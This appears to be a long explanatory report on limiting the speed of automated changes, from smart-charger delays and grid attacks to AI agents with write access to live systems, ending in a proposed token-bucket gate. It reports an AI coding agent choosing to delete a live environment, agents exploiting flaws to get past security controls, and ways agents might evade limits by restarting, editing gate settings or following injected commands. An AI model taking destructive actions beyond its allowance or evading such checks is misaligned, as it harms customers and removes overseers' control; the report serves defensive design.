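The delay barely affects most drivers. An average wait of five minutes postpones about 0.6 kilowatt-hours of charging, enough to drive about two miles, and a car that stays plugged in overnight still ends up with the same charge.

The delay is more necessary because the same regulations require sellers to set chargers to avoid charging between 8 and 11 a.m. and between 4 and 10 p.m. on weekdays, unless the charger comes with a demand-response agreement. If owners accept such a setting, their chargers could all start at 10 p.m. The department had heard warnings that off-peak charging would create a second peak, and hoped that sellers would choose different starting times if it fixed only the hours to avoid.

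### Ways around the delay

A random delay resembles a staged rollout without health checks. In the trade-off formula from earlier, the propagation time T is ten minutes, but somebody has to notice the mistake and stop the rest. Suppose a charging company's software wrongly starts a million chargers and its staff notice after three minutes. By then 300,000 are running and drawing 2.1 GW. Even if the company can cancel the other 700,000 at once, its stop order counts as a change in the rate of charging, so each of the 300,000 may take up to ten minutes to stop. The rule has no general exemption for corrections, unlike the rollout systems that let reversals through immediately.

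Drivers can also defeat the delay if enough of them override it at once. The Energy Networks Association's *Randomised delay for grid stability*, in which network companies seek a replacement for the delay, lists simultaneous overrides as a problem. Sygensys mentions "panic charging", which might follow a storm warning or a rumour of power cuts. Most people wouldn't override the delay in the same second, so demand would probably ramp up steeply rather than jump.

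An intruder who controlled a charging company's server might get around the delay by shortening its maximum remotely before sending a command, or by disguising the command as a response service. Whether either would work depends on how the manufacturer has protected those functions. The regulations require chargers to have unique passwords, encrypt what they send and reject software updates that aren't authentic. But the Department for Transport conceded that rules for devices alone could not fully deal with cyber attacks or grid stability, and promised further rules for the companies that control the devices.

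### Heat pumps, batteries and the companies that control them

In December 2025 the UK government published a draft of its *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, which would replace the 2021 charger regulations and extend the random delay to electric heating and home batteries. The rule would cover heat pumps, storage heaters and electric hot-water cylinders with a heat output of up to 45 kilowatts, and batteries that hold at least one kilowatt-hour. Heating may need the delay even more than cars do, because after a power cut on a winter evening every house is cold and almost every heater would start when the supply returned.

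In August 2026 the government still planned to apply the new requirements to heating and batteries from 31 December 2027. Replacements for defective appliances would be exempt for another two years.

Companies that control these appliances remotely will need a separate licence. If Parliament agrees, they will be able to apply from March 2027 and will need the licence from March 2028, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026). If Ofgem, the energy regulator, hasn't decided on an application by the end of that year, the applicant will receive the licence automatically. This delay ends in permission, unlike the waiting periods in earlier sections that give somebody time to object.

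The government wants households and businesses to be able to shift 10 to 12 GW of demand by 2030, roughly six times the largest loss the grid is planned to withstand. No single company would control all of this demand, but several might respond to the same price by sending the same command at the same time.

The department also intends to exempt companies that control appliances only for the customer's benefit and not to provide services to network operators or electricity traders, though it is still collecting comments on the wording. The exemption would spare small firms some paperwork, but the grid reacts the same way to a jump in demand whatever the purpose of the command. A rule based on how much power a company controls would follow the risk more closely. The UK government's *Large Load Controllers* (2026), a June consultation, moves in that direction with a plan to bring organisations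 that remotely control large loads under the security regulations for essential services.

### Simulated attacks through household devices

Researchers disagree about how much damage an attacker could do by switching appliances on or off. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated an attacker who had taken over large numbers of internet-connected air conditioners and heaters. On a small test grid with nine nodes, a sudden 30% rise in demand caused every generator to disconnect. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak, a 1% rise overloaded some power lines, their failure overloaded others, and the cascade cut off 86% of demand. The attacker would have needed about 210,000 air conditioners to cause that 1% rise.

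The Polish result depends on where the grid is already under strain, since a little extra power can make a nearly full line fail. It also depends on what happens after the first failures. In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) found that the earlier analysis had left out much of the equipment that protects a grid against ordinary accidents. They built a simulator that included this equipment and used it to simulate attacks on a large North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes. Some attacks split the grid or forced it to disconnect customers in a controlled way, but the protections prevented a general blackout under a wide variety of attacks.

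Controlled disconnection limits an attack because it restores the balance quickly and cuts power to some of the attacker's devices. The disconnected customers still lose power, so an attacker who wants to leave a million homes without power for an hour, as happened by accident in 2019, may succeed even if the protection works perfectly. Sygensys warns that this defence will weaken as more cars feed electricity back into the grid, because disconnecting a district will also remove the power its cars are supplying.

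Cardenas later joined Shekari and Beyah in questioning the reassuring result. *MaDIoT 2.0* examined the assumption that existing protections are enough and argued that an attacker who knows more about the grid can do more harm. The studies are compatible because switching devices at random mostly triggers protections that engineers designed for random failures, while an informed attacker can look for the places where those protections are weakest. Nobody can test such an attack on a live grid, so estimates of the danger depend on how well each model represents the protections and the attacker's knowledge.

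A random delay would make some of these attacks much harder. *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) describes an attacker who measures the grid's frequency with a cheap sensor at any socket and switches devices on and off in response, so that each swing in frequency adds to the last. The swings last seconds, so the attacker needs precise timing. If each device waits a different time, up to ten minutes, the switching spreads across hundreds of swings and mostly cancels out. The delay helps only if the attacker's commands have to pass through it, because an attacker who has replaced the devices' software can remove the delay.

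### Fast responses that need no command

Some equipment has to respond far faster than any of these delays allow. In the example above, the loss of 1.8 GW took the frequency to the disconnection level in about three seconds. Britain's grid operator therefore pays for a service called Dynamic Containment, in which providers, mostly large batteries, must deliver their full response within one second.

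A battery can do this safely because it responds to the frequency it measures where it is connected, without waiting for a command. It follows a fixed curve, with almost no response close to 50 Hz and its full response once the frequency is half a hertz away. The response corrects itself because the battery reduces it as the frequency recovers. If one battery has a faulty sensor, the others measure the resulting change in frequency and compensate.

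A remote command has no such correction built in. It reaches every device even if it is wrong, and stays in force until somebody sends another. One software error or stolen password can move all the devices at once. To misuse the batteries' local response, however, an intruder would have to reprogram them or disturb the whole grid's frequency. It is therefore reasonable to let devices act on their own measurements within a second but make them wait minutes before obeying a distant server.

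Devices that respond locally can still fail together if they all have the same settings. During the 2019 disturbance, many small generators disconnected because it triggered protective settings meant to detect nearby faults, which made the shortage worse. The routers at Optus failed in much the same way. Britain later had to change the settings at thousands of generating sites, and Sygensys wants better standards for chargers now to avoid having to do the same in millions of homes. A response that grows gradually with the size of the disturbance is safer than a switch that trips at one value, because small differences between devices then spread out their reactions.

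The British exemption for response services doesn't follow this division exactly, because it covers any charger that a third party controls to provide such a service, including by remote command. Capping how much power each company may move without a delay could narrow the gap. At 7 kW per charger, a cap of 1.8 GW would allow about 257,000 chargers, but a prudent operator would set the cap well below 1.8 GW in case two companies made the same mistake.

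### Set-point limits and the Oldsmar water plant

Factories and water plants use similar limits on individual machines. An operator chooses a target value, called a set point, for a quantity such as temperature or concentration, and a controller adjusts pumps and valves to reach and maintain it. Engineers can restrict the set point to a safe range, limit the size of each change, or limit how fast the set point moves.

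An incident in Oldsmar, Florida, on 5 February 2021 shows why these restrictions matter. Somebody raised a water treatment plant's set point for sodium hydroxide, which reduces the acidity of drinking water, from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. In Good Morning America's *Florida city's water treatment system hacked*, the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, said the intrusion lasted three to five minutes. An operator saw the change and reversed it immediately. News media around the world reported the incident as an attempt to poison a town because sodium hydroxide is the main ingredient of liquid drain cleaner.

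City manager Al Braithwaite said that acidity alarms would have alerted staff in time even if nobody had seen the change, according to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021). Officials told Connecticut Public (2021) that the water would have taken more than a day to reach any customer. In Schwartau's terms, the tanks and pipes gave the plant a protection time of over a day, while detection and reaction took a few minutes.

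There may have been no intruder. According to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023), Braithwaite told a conference in March 2023 that the incident was a "non-event", probably a mistake by the same employee who was praised for catching it. He said the FBI had concluded after four months that "it didn't happen". The FBI was more cautious, saying only that it had found no evidence of a cyberattack. The cause is therefore unproven, but most of the reason to cite Oldsmar as an attack is gone.

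The case for set-point limits is the same either way, because a controller that refuses 11,100 parts per million will refuse it from an intruder and from a tired employee. The kind of limit makes a large difference, as some invented figures for the Oldsmar plant show:

| Limit | Effect on a change from 100 to 11,100 parts per million |
|---|---|
| Nothing above 200 | The controller rejects it |
| No single change above 10% | 50 changes in a row would achieve it |
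| No rise faster than 10 per minute | It would take over 18 hours, and reach only 150 in five minutes |

The limit on the size of each change is the weakest of these, because a program could make all 50 changes in seconds. The limit on speed gives alarms and staff time to act, but an operator with a legitimate reason to go from 100 to 130 has to wait three minutes. The fixed range doesn't interfere with ordinary use, but somebody has to know in advance which values are safe, and the safe values can change with the quality of the incoming water.

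Engineers also have to decide whether a limit applies to increases, reductions or both. If the limit of 10 per minute covered reductions too, an operator who found the set point at 11,100 would need over 18 hours to bring it back to 100. At Oldsmar, too much sodium hydroxide was a far more urgent danger than too little, so the plant could limit only increases and let staff make reductions at once. In some processes, neither direction is always safe. For instance, cooling a reactor too quickly can crack it, and cooling it too slowly can let a reaction run out of control. Plants with such processes usually have a separate shutdown system that bypasses the ordinary limits and carries out one tested sequence.

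A software limit doesn't protect a plant from anyone who can change the limit. After the Oldsmar incident, US federal agencies advised water plants to add physical safeguards, such as a smaller chemical pump or a smaller tank. A pump that can deliver at most 200 parts per million can't deliver 11,100, even if someone enters that setting. It also can't deliver 250 if treatment requires it, so the plant has to keep a second pump that someone must switch on in person.

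## What is known about AI agents that change live systems

The automation in the earlier sections, such as Cloudflare's routing program in Miami, made changes that engineers had specified in advance. An AI agent with write access chooses which change to make, so a change can take effect before any person has considered it. There is still little public evidence about such agents in live systems, and most of it comes from a few outages at Amazon (which denies that AI caused them), a Microsoft engineer's account of a system used there, and a small laboratory test.

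### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, one of AWS's two regions in mainland China lost Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is roughly the servers, settings and other resources on which a service runs.

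The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that these engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. It described a second outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied the next day, blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it denied that a second event had affected AWS. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live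 systems that customers use.

The two accounts are largely compatible, since the agent could have chosen a destructive change and the engineer's permissions could have allowed it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But if most engineers would have made a smaller repair, using an agent still made the outage more likely. Whether they would have depends on the problem Kiro was meant to solve, which Amazon's statement doesn't describe.

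A limit on how often the agent could act would not have helped, because one deletion was enough. A cap on the number of services or regions a change could affect would probably have allowed the deletion, which affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions. But a cap on the share of Cost Explorer's resources that one change could remove within a region would have blocked it.

A delay with a review is the most promising of the three. A second engineer would have needed much less expertise to question the deletion of a live environment than to spot the fault in the Miami change. Amazon's peer review is such a delay, although its length depends on how carefully the reviewer reads. The review is also more independent than Kiro's default request for authorisation, which goes to the person who gave the agent the task.

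Faster detection might not have saved much time. Engineers can reverse a bad setting by restoring the last one that worked, but they have to rebuild a deleted environment before they can apply any settings to it. This may be why the interruption lasted 13 hours, though Amazon hasn't said how long each part of the recovery took.

### Amazon's retail outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the worst, a six-hour outage in which shoppers couldn't check out or see their account details or product prices.

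Amazon discussed the incidents at a meeting on 10 March. According to the Financial Times, a document for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but the reference was gone before the meeting began. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, told staff that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" into changes to the most important parts of the site. NDTV reports that the measures cover roughly 335 systems, all of which directly affect customers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the measures as temporary.

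The new rules would require engineers to document their changes more thoroughly and get additional approvals, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*. Treadwell also promised more lasting safeguards, some using fixed rules and others using AI agents.

Amazon disputed much of this in a statement on 11 March, according to Quinn (2026) in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon considered the cause unrelated to AI. It said its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have", which implies that its limits on how far an error could spread were inadequate.

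Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. That denial is consistent with extra approvals for every change to the 335 systems, whether or not the engineer used AI. It is harder to reconcile with the Financial Times report reproduced in Nexa's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, which says Treadwell's briefing note requires junior and mid-level engineers to get approval from more senior colleagues for any AI-assisted change. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats this requirement as established and as a sign that Amazon has put humans back in the loop, but the evidence for the requirement is still disputed.

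In the wiki incident, the engineer acted on the tool's advice, so a person was already in the loop. An extra approval helps only if the approver has better information. A senior engineer who knew the wiki was out of date could have stopped the change, but one who checked it against the same wiki page would probably have approved it.

Job cuts are another possible explanation for the outages. Amazon cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Engineers told reporters they were dealing with more incidents that needed a rapid response, while Amazon denied that the cuts had contributed. Amazon was also expanding its use of AI at the time, and a few outages aren't enough to tell which mattered more.

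If the 90 days began with the meeting, they ended around 8 June 2026. There seems to be no public report of whether Amazon then dropped, extended or replaced the measures. Amazon was still encouraging its engineers to use AI that October, when Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, published a memo urging them to apply it to their daily work as soon as possible. The memo concedes that counting code changes or the amount of text AI tools process is a deeply flawed way to measure engineers' work, and that such counts could do harm if they became targets.

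Later outages don't show whether the measures worked either. On the morning of Black Friday, 27 November 2026, one tracking site counted 1,452 complaints about Amazon in an hour, compared with a usual 62, according to International Business Times Australia's *Amazon Down On Black Friday*. Amazon hadn't given a cause by then, and it could have been heavy traffic. A fair test would compare incidents per change on the 335 systems before, during and after the 90 days, but Amazon hasn't published those figures.

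### Microsoft's repair agents

Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a system that repairs faults in a large cloud network without waiting for an engineer. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking division and published the paper in June 2026. The system divides each repair among four agents:

- The intake agent classifies the incident, judges how urgent it is and decides whether the system can handle it.
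- The planning agent identifies the likeliest cause and writes a repair plan, including conditions for stopping.
- The execution agent locks the devices it needs, records their current state and carries out the plan step by step.
- The verification agent checks the devices' health during a bake time and reverses the repair if the checks fail.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so critical decisions require several separate runs of a model to agree. Conventional programs with fixed rules also check each plan before the execution agent can act on it.

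The system limits both how often agents may act and how many devices they may affect at once. Before each action, it checks which customers a failure would harm, whether other equipment could take over, and whether work elsewhere would make the failure worse. If the possible reach exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the action and passes the incident to a person. Google's CAPA applies similar checks to conventional programs.

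Agents gain authority in stages. At level 0 an agent only suggests actions, and at level 1 it acts after a person approves. At level 2 it acts alone and a person reviews the result later. At level 3 it handles approved kinds of incident with no human involvement, and at level 4 it can also refine its own procedures. Kiro works at level 1 by default, but the AWS employee said engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which sounds more like level 2 or 3.

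To be promoted, an agent must perform well for a minimum period on five measures: its success rate, its speed, how often it acts unnecessarily, how often the system reverses its repairs and how often people overrule it. Demotion is automatic. An agent loses authority over one kind of incident if it fails at that kind too often within a set time. If failures rise across all kinds, the whole system can go back to only giving advice.

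Demotion happens only after an agent fails, so other limits must keep those early failures small. An agent that loses its authority after three failures in an hour, and may affect five devices at a time, could damage up to 15 devices before it is demoted. Without the limit on devices, its first failure could be a disaster. A good record is also weak evidence about unfamiliar work, as CrowdStrike's July 2024 update showed. Promoting agents separately for each kind of incident reduces this problem, but two incidents of the same kind can still differ in important ways.

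Malik also requires every action to be reversible, which would have prohibited deleting the Cost Explorer environment unless the agent could restore it.

The system's developer reports that it resolves over 90% of well-understood failures without human help, in minutes rather than hours. According to the developer, the system acts unnecessarily in less than 5% of cases, and none of these unnecessary actions has had an effect that customers could see. The paper gives only percentages, without the number of incidents, actions or devices behind them.

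The missing numbers matter most for the claim of no visible harm. As a rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in n cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3/n. That is one action in 100 after 300 harmless actions, and one in 10,000 after 30,000. The missing numbers also matter for the unnecessary actions, because a 5% rate would mean one needless change a week for a system that acts 20 times a week, but 50 a day for one that acts 1,000 times a day.

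The comparison with human repair times is also hard to interpret. The agents get the failures that engineers understand best, which people would presumably also fix faster than average. Unless the human baseline covers the same kinds of failure, some of the improvement may come from which failures the agents are given.

### Testing the agent's tools

*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark from the University of Rome Tor Vergata and Nokia, is much smaller but publishes its counts. It tested whether an agent configures a network more reliably when it works through a more restrictive interface. It kept the language model, instructions and step limit the same, and changed only the tools through which the agent could act.

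With a raw shell, the agent could type any command on a device. A bounded command line allowed only configuration commands and let the agent restore an earlier snapshot. A third version also blocked a list of destructive commands. In the most restrictive interface, the agent filled in a structured request for a service instead of typing device commands. A conventional program then applied the request across the network, tested the result and undid everything if a step failed.

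The researchers emulated a network of about 25 nodes and filled it with roughly ten kinds of existing service, each with thousands of settings or rules, so a careless change could break something that another customer was using. The agent had to set up a new service or make five changes to a customer's network of 25 sites. In some runs the researchers also caused faults, such as lost packets and isolated nodes.

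| Interface | New service | Five changes to a live network | New service, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | 4 of 20 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Bounded command line | 7 of 20 | not tested | 2 of 4 |
| The same, with forbidden commands | 11 of 20 | not tested | 1 of 4 |
| Structured service request | not tested | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

The six-to-nothing result is unlikely to be luck, because if both interfaces were equally good, the chance of all six paired runs favouring the same one would be about 3%. With the raw shell, the agent got about 85% of the required connections working every time, but used up its 40 steps before finishing. With structured requests, it needed three steps and about a ninth as much text. Because the shell runs stopped at the limit, nobody knows how many steps the agent would have needed to finish.

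These differences also affect how much a frequency limit restrains an agent. At one action a minute, the agent with structured requests would finish in three minutes, while the agent with the shell would still not have finished after 40. Each of those three actions can change several devices, so a limit that counts actions restrains an agent less when its interface lets each action change more.

No run with any interface damaged an existing customer's service. Bracciale and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents, which gave up rather than corrupt other services, and partly to the network, which kept each customer's routes separate. They expect damage to be more likely in equipment where customers share settings, such as a firewall with one set of rules.

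The result is only partly reassuring because there were few runs. The agent caused no damage in 30 runs with the raw shell or in 10 with structured requests. By an exact calculation, this is consistent with a true rate of damaging runs of up to about one in ten with the raw shell and one in four with structured requests. Bracciale and colleagues set a target of about one damaging run in 100,000, which would take some 300,000 clean runs to support. They also acknowledge that the structured interface had other advantages, including more engineering work behind it and less need to inspect the network while the faults were disrupting it.

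An agent's access to information can matter as much as its power to act. Bracciale and colleagues cite another benchmark, *OperAID*, in which an agent that repaired mobile-network software succeeded in 11% of cases at first and 61% after it received tools for observing the system. The tools were read-only, so they added no risk of a bad change.

### Agents on call

Some engineers now want agents to respond first when a live system fails. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on this idea, proposes that an agent investigate each alert, fix what it can and call a person only for problems it can't solve. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), who writes the blog *Surfing Complexity*, expects some teams to try this and thinks it will often work. Hochstein is more worried about the rare cases in which it doesn't.

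In his view, an agent on call is a form of control automation, like an aircraft's automatic flight controls, because operations work consists of actions that keep a system healthy. A controller has to be more complex to handle a wider variety of conditions, which is why AI agents might succeed where simpler programs can't. But greater complexity also makes the controller's behaviour harder to understand. This matters little until the system enters a state that the controller can't handle, when people have to understand both the original fault and whatever the controller has done about it.

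Hochstein argues that agents make this worse because they don't act as a colleague would. He points to a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents pursued their goals by exploiting previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls. He expects more capable models to behave in more complex ways, but not necessarily more like humans.

In the incident he predicts, an agent encounters a fault it can't fix but doesn't call anyone. It tries a repair, makes the problem worse and tries again. By the time people join in, they face a fault that was already too hard for the agent, in a system the agent has since changed. They may even have to work against the agent as it keeps making changes.

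Engineers have already had to stop ordinary programs by hand, in Miami and during the AWS outage of October 2025. They could work out what those programs would do next by reading their rules. The new difficulty is that they can't do this reliably with a language model.

A frequency limit would help much more here than in the Cost Explorer case. If an engineer takes half an hour to notice the problem, an agent that tries a new repair every two minutes will have made 15 changes by then, perhaps each on top of the last. An agent limited to one change every ten minutes will have made three, which an engineer can examine one by one. The limit would also delay a successful repair if the right fix was the agent's fourth or fifth attempt.

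Malik's system partly addresses Hochstein's worry by calling people in when an agent's confidence is low, when an incident looks unlike earlier ones or when failures accumulate. But an agent can be confident and wrong, and a new fault can look like an old one, so the limit on failures may be the most dependable of the three. Hochstein's scenario is still a prediction, and he doesn't estimate how often it will happen.

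### Is speed to blame?

Commentary on the Amazon outages often blames speed, but the word can mean different things. Olejnik, a security researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), accepts that companies will deploy AI and objects only to "speed for its own sake". He warns that a company can lose safety checks if it moves too quickly from human-centred coding to AI-run systems. His warning is about how fast a company hands over work, whereas a speed cap applies to each change. A company could adopt agents quickly and still make them wait a day before every change.

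Little evidence suggests that the speed of an individual change caused either of the Amazon incidents in which an AI tool's role is reasonably clear. The published explanations for the Cost Explorer interruption concern the agent's choice, the engineer's permissions and the missing second approval. Amazon blames the retail incident on outdated information in a wiki and a user error whose effects spread too far. Slower execution might have reduced the harm by giving someone time to notice the problem, but it wouldn't have corrected the permissions or the wiki.

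Agents could also do harm by increasing the number of changes, even if each one is as safe as before. If one change in a thousand is faulty, a network with 43 changes a day gets a bad one about every 23 days. With twice as many changes, it gets one about every 12 days, and its reviewers have half as long to examine each change. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Even if the rate of mistakes per change is no higher, the total number of outages could still rise.

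Neither technical paper tested the effect of delay. Malik's agents work much faster than people and reportedly do no visible harm, but Malik doesn't compare them with the same agents made to wait longer. Bracciale and colleagues varied the agent's tools but not its pace, and saw no damage that a delay could have prevented.

Researchers could test the effect of a delay directly by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without it, on a network where a mistake can spread to other customers. If the delay cut the share of damaging runs from 2% to 1%, they would need about 2,300 runs with the delay and 2,300 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. *ANI-Gamut*'s pilot had 88 runs in total.

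## Designing a speed limit for an AI agent

An operator can build a speed limit for an AI agent from parts that engineers already use for other purposes. No published experiment shows how long an agent's changes should wait, and nobody seems to have tested the whole combination. The design below is a proposal for a hypothetical network of 400 routers managed by AI agents with write access, and its numbers only illustrate how the parts fit together.

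### Where to enforce the limit

The easiest cap to write is a line in the agent's instructions, such as "make at most ten changes an hour". It is also the weakest, because it works only if the agent counts correctly and obeys. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warn that agents may bypass their instructions to achieve an objective. Outsiders can also interfere by hiding commands in text the agent will read, such as a support ticket.

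The limit therefore belongs in a gate, a conventional program between the agents and the routers. The routers accept changes only from the gate, and the agents don't have the routers' passwords. Google's regulation layer restricts conventional programs in this way. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in network and cloud operations, recommends the same separation for agents. The model proposes a change, and an independent check that the model can't bypass determines whether the change is carried out.

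The gate also has to count the changes itself, so that an agent can't get a fresh allowance by restarting. Some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and the gate should count the sub-agents' changes toward the original agent's limit. Agents shouldn't be able to edit the gate's settings, because they could then raise their own limits.

### The token bucket

Network engineers have long used a method called the token bucket to limit traffic, and it works equally well for configuration changes. The bucket holds up to b tokens, and the gate adds r tokens a minute until the bucket is full. Every change requires some tokens. If the bucket has enough, the gate removes them and lets the change through; otherwise the change waits.

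At the start of any period of t minutes, the bucket holds at most b tokens, and the gate adds at most r × t more. The total cost of an agent's changes in that period is therefore at most

b + r × t

Suppose b is 20, r is 0.5 and changing one router uses one token. An agent that has been idle can change 20 routers at once, then one more every two minutes, which makes 50 in the first hour. A simple quota of 50 an hour would allow the same number in that hour, but an agent could use up one hour's quota at 10:59 and the next hour's at 11:00, changing 100 routers in about two minutes. The bucket would allow 21 in that time.

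The formula also helps an operator choose b and r. If staff take 20 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, it can change 30 routers in that time, or 7.5% of the network. Setting b to 5 and r to 1.25 gives the same 30 routers after 20 minutes. These settings let the agent make 75 changes an hour in steady work instead of 30, but only five at once in an emergency. They are also riskier if staff are slower than expected, because after 40 minutes the total can reach 55 routers instead of 40.

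Because the bucket refills, an agent that keeps trying a useless repair could continue indefinitely at one change every two minutes. Bilal and colleagues note that an agent's procedure is guaranteed to end only if its budget counters never decrease and it must stop at a fixed total. The gate therefore also needs a fixed allowance for each incident, perhaps 40 tokens, after which the agent must hand the problem to a person.

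### What a change should cost

If every change uses one token, an agent can do the most damage by making each change as large as possible. The number of tokens should therefore depend on how much the change affects and how easy it is to reverse. In this example, the gate counts the routers whose traffic would suffer if the change were wrong. It multiplies that number by 1 if it can undo the change itself, or by 5 if somebody would have to travel to the equipment.

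| Change | Routers affected if wrong | Multiplier | Price in tokens | Wait if the bucket is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one address on one router | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| Move traffic off a link that four routers share | 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 minutes |
| Change the address that staff use to reach a remote router | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 minutes |
| Edit the policy for what a border router announces | 15 | 1 | 15 | 30 minutes |
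| Edit a template that every router uses | 400 | 1 | 400 | The gate refuses it |

The gate rejects the last change because the bucket never holds more than 20 tokens. The burst size b therefore also caps the size of any single change, so an agent that needs to edit the template has to ask a person to start a staged rollout.

The gate must calculate for itself how many tokens a change requires, since an agent that misunderstands a change will probably misjudge its reach too. Counting the edited devices isn't enough, because by that measure Cloudflare's Miami change would have required one token. Batfish, a tool that Bilal and colleagues describe, builds a model of a network from its configuration files and predicts what a change would do. A gate with such a tool could have based the number of tokens for the Miami change on the routes it would leak.

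A model can also be wrong or out of date, so an unfamiliar change should cost more. Bilal and colleagues suggest a risk score with three parts:

risk = α × reach + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

Test coverage is the share of the changed lines and their effects that existing tests exercise. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ. In the survey, a change passes only if its risk score is below a threshold. A threshold alone would let an agent make any number of changes that each score just below it. Deducting each change's score from a fixed allowance would also limit their total risk.

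### One cap for all the agents

Suppose 50 agents manage the network, each with its own bucket of 20 tokens. If one agent makes a mistake, its bucket limits the damage to 30 routers in 20 minutes. But if all 50 use the same language model and read the same faulty instructions, they may make the same mistake at the same time, much as the routers at Optus failed together. Their full buckets hold 1,000 tokens in total, enough to change every router in the network at once.

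The gate therefore needs a shared bucket as well, and each change has to take tokens from both. With a shared burst of 40 tokens and a refill of one token a minute, all the agents together can affect at most 60 routers in 20 minutes, or 15% of the network. This limit still allows ordinary work. The refill adds 1,440 tokens a day, which would allow an average of 33 tokens per change at the 43 changes a day in *RoutingBench*.

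The separate buckets are still useful because they stop one faulty agent from using up the shared allowance immediately. But two agents that each use half a token a minute together take the whole shared refill, and the others have to wait. Engineers need their own reserve so that they can make repairs when the agents have emptied the shared bucket.

A shared cap also doesn't detect conflicts between changes. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes how one controller might use more of a network's resources to carry more traffic while another cuts resources to save energy. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they can make the service worse. Similar conflicts can occur in mobile networks with open interfaces, where programs from different developers adjust the same settings.

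Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and watching for changes that make them false. If a configuration change has waited for tokens, the gate could use such a record to recheck it just before it takes effect.

### Confirm or revert

Many routers can apply a configuration change provisionally. The router starts a timer when it applies the change, and restores the previous configuration if nobody confirms the change before the timer runs out. Juniper's routers have long had this feature, and NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network equipment, includes it as an option. In both, the timer defaults to ten minutes. The feature is particularly useful when an engineer accidentally cuts off their own connection to a router, because the router then restores the working configuration automatically.

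A separate monitor or a person should confirm an AI agent's changes after looking at the traffic. If the agent confirms its own changes, the timer protects against a lost connection but not against a bad decision. With a ten-minute timer and a required confirmation, the Miami leak might have ended at about 20:35, before the network team had begun to investigate, instead of at 20:50. If a program had confirmed the change just because the router was still responding, the timer would have made no difference.

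The gate also has to record which changes failed, so that an agent can't resubmit them. It should allow only one unconfirmed change per router, because a router that restores its old configuration might otherwise also remove a later change that was working. If every change must wait out a full ten-minute timer, this rule limits each router to six changes an hour.

When several changes in a row have caused trouble, undoing the latest one may not be enough. The gate should keep the last known good configuration from before the agent began work on the incident, stored where the agent can't overwrite it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian government's policy, similarly calls for a kill switch and a way to restore the "last known safe state". The kill switch has to be used before the restore, or the agent may start changing the restored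 configuration.

### When an undo does harm

Undoing a change can cause an outage if something else depends on it. Suppose one agent moves a site's traffic to a new link at 10:00, and the router will undo the move after ten minutes unless somebody confirms it. At 10:05 a second agent sees that the old link is idle and switches it off for maintenance. Nobody confirms the move, so at 10:10 the router sends the traffic back to a link that is off. The gate could prevent this by reserving the old link until somebody confirms the move.

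A change is even harder to undo when it affects stored data. Bilal and colleagues, for example, class changes to a database's structure as high-risk because their side effects can last a long time. Restoring the old structure may lose data that customers have saved since the change.

Automatic rollback also makes mistakes. Bilal and colleagues use 40 invented test rollouts, half of them harmful, to illustrate how to score it. The system reverses 18 of the 20 harmful changes and 2 of the 20 healthy ones. These results overstate how well it would work in live networks, where harmful changes are much rarer. If only 1% of changes were harmful, the same system would correctly reverse 9 changes in every 1,000 and wrongly reverse 99. Each needless reversal briefly disrupts traffic and delays the agent's work.

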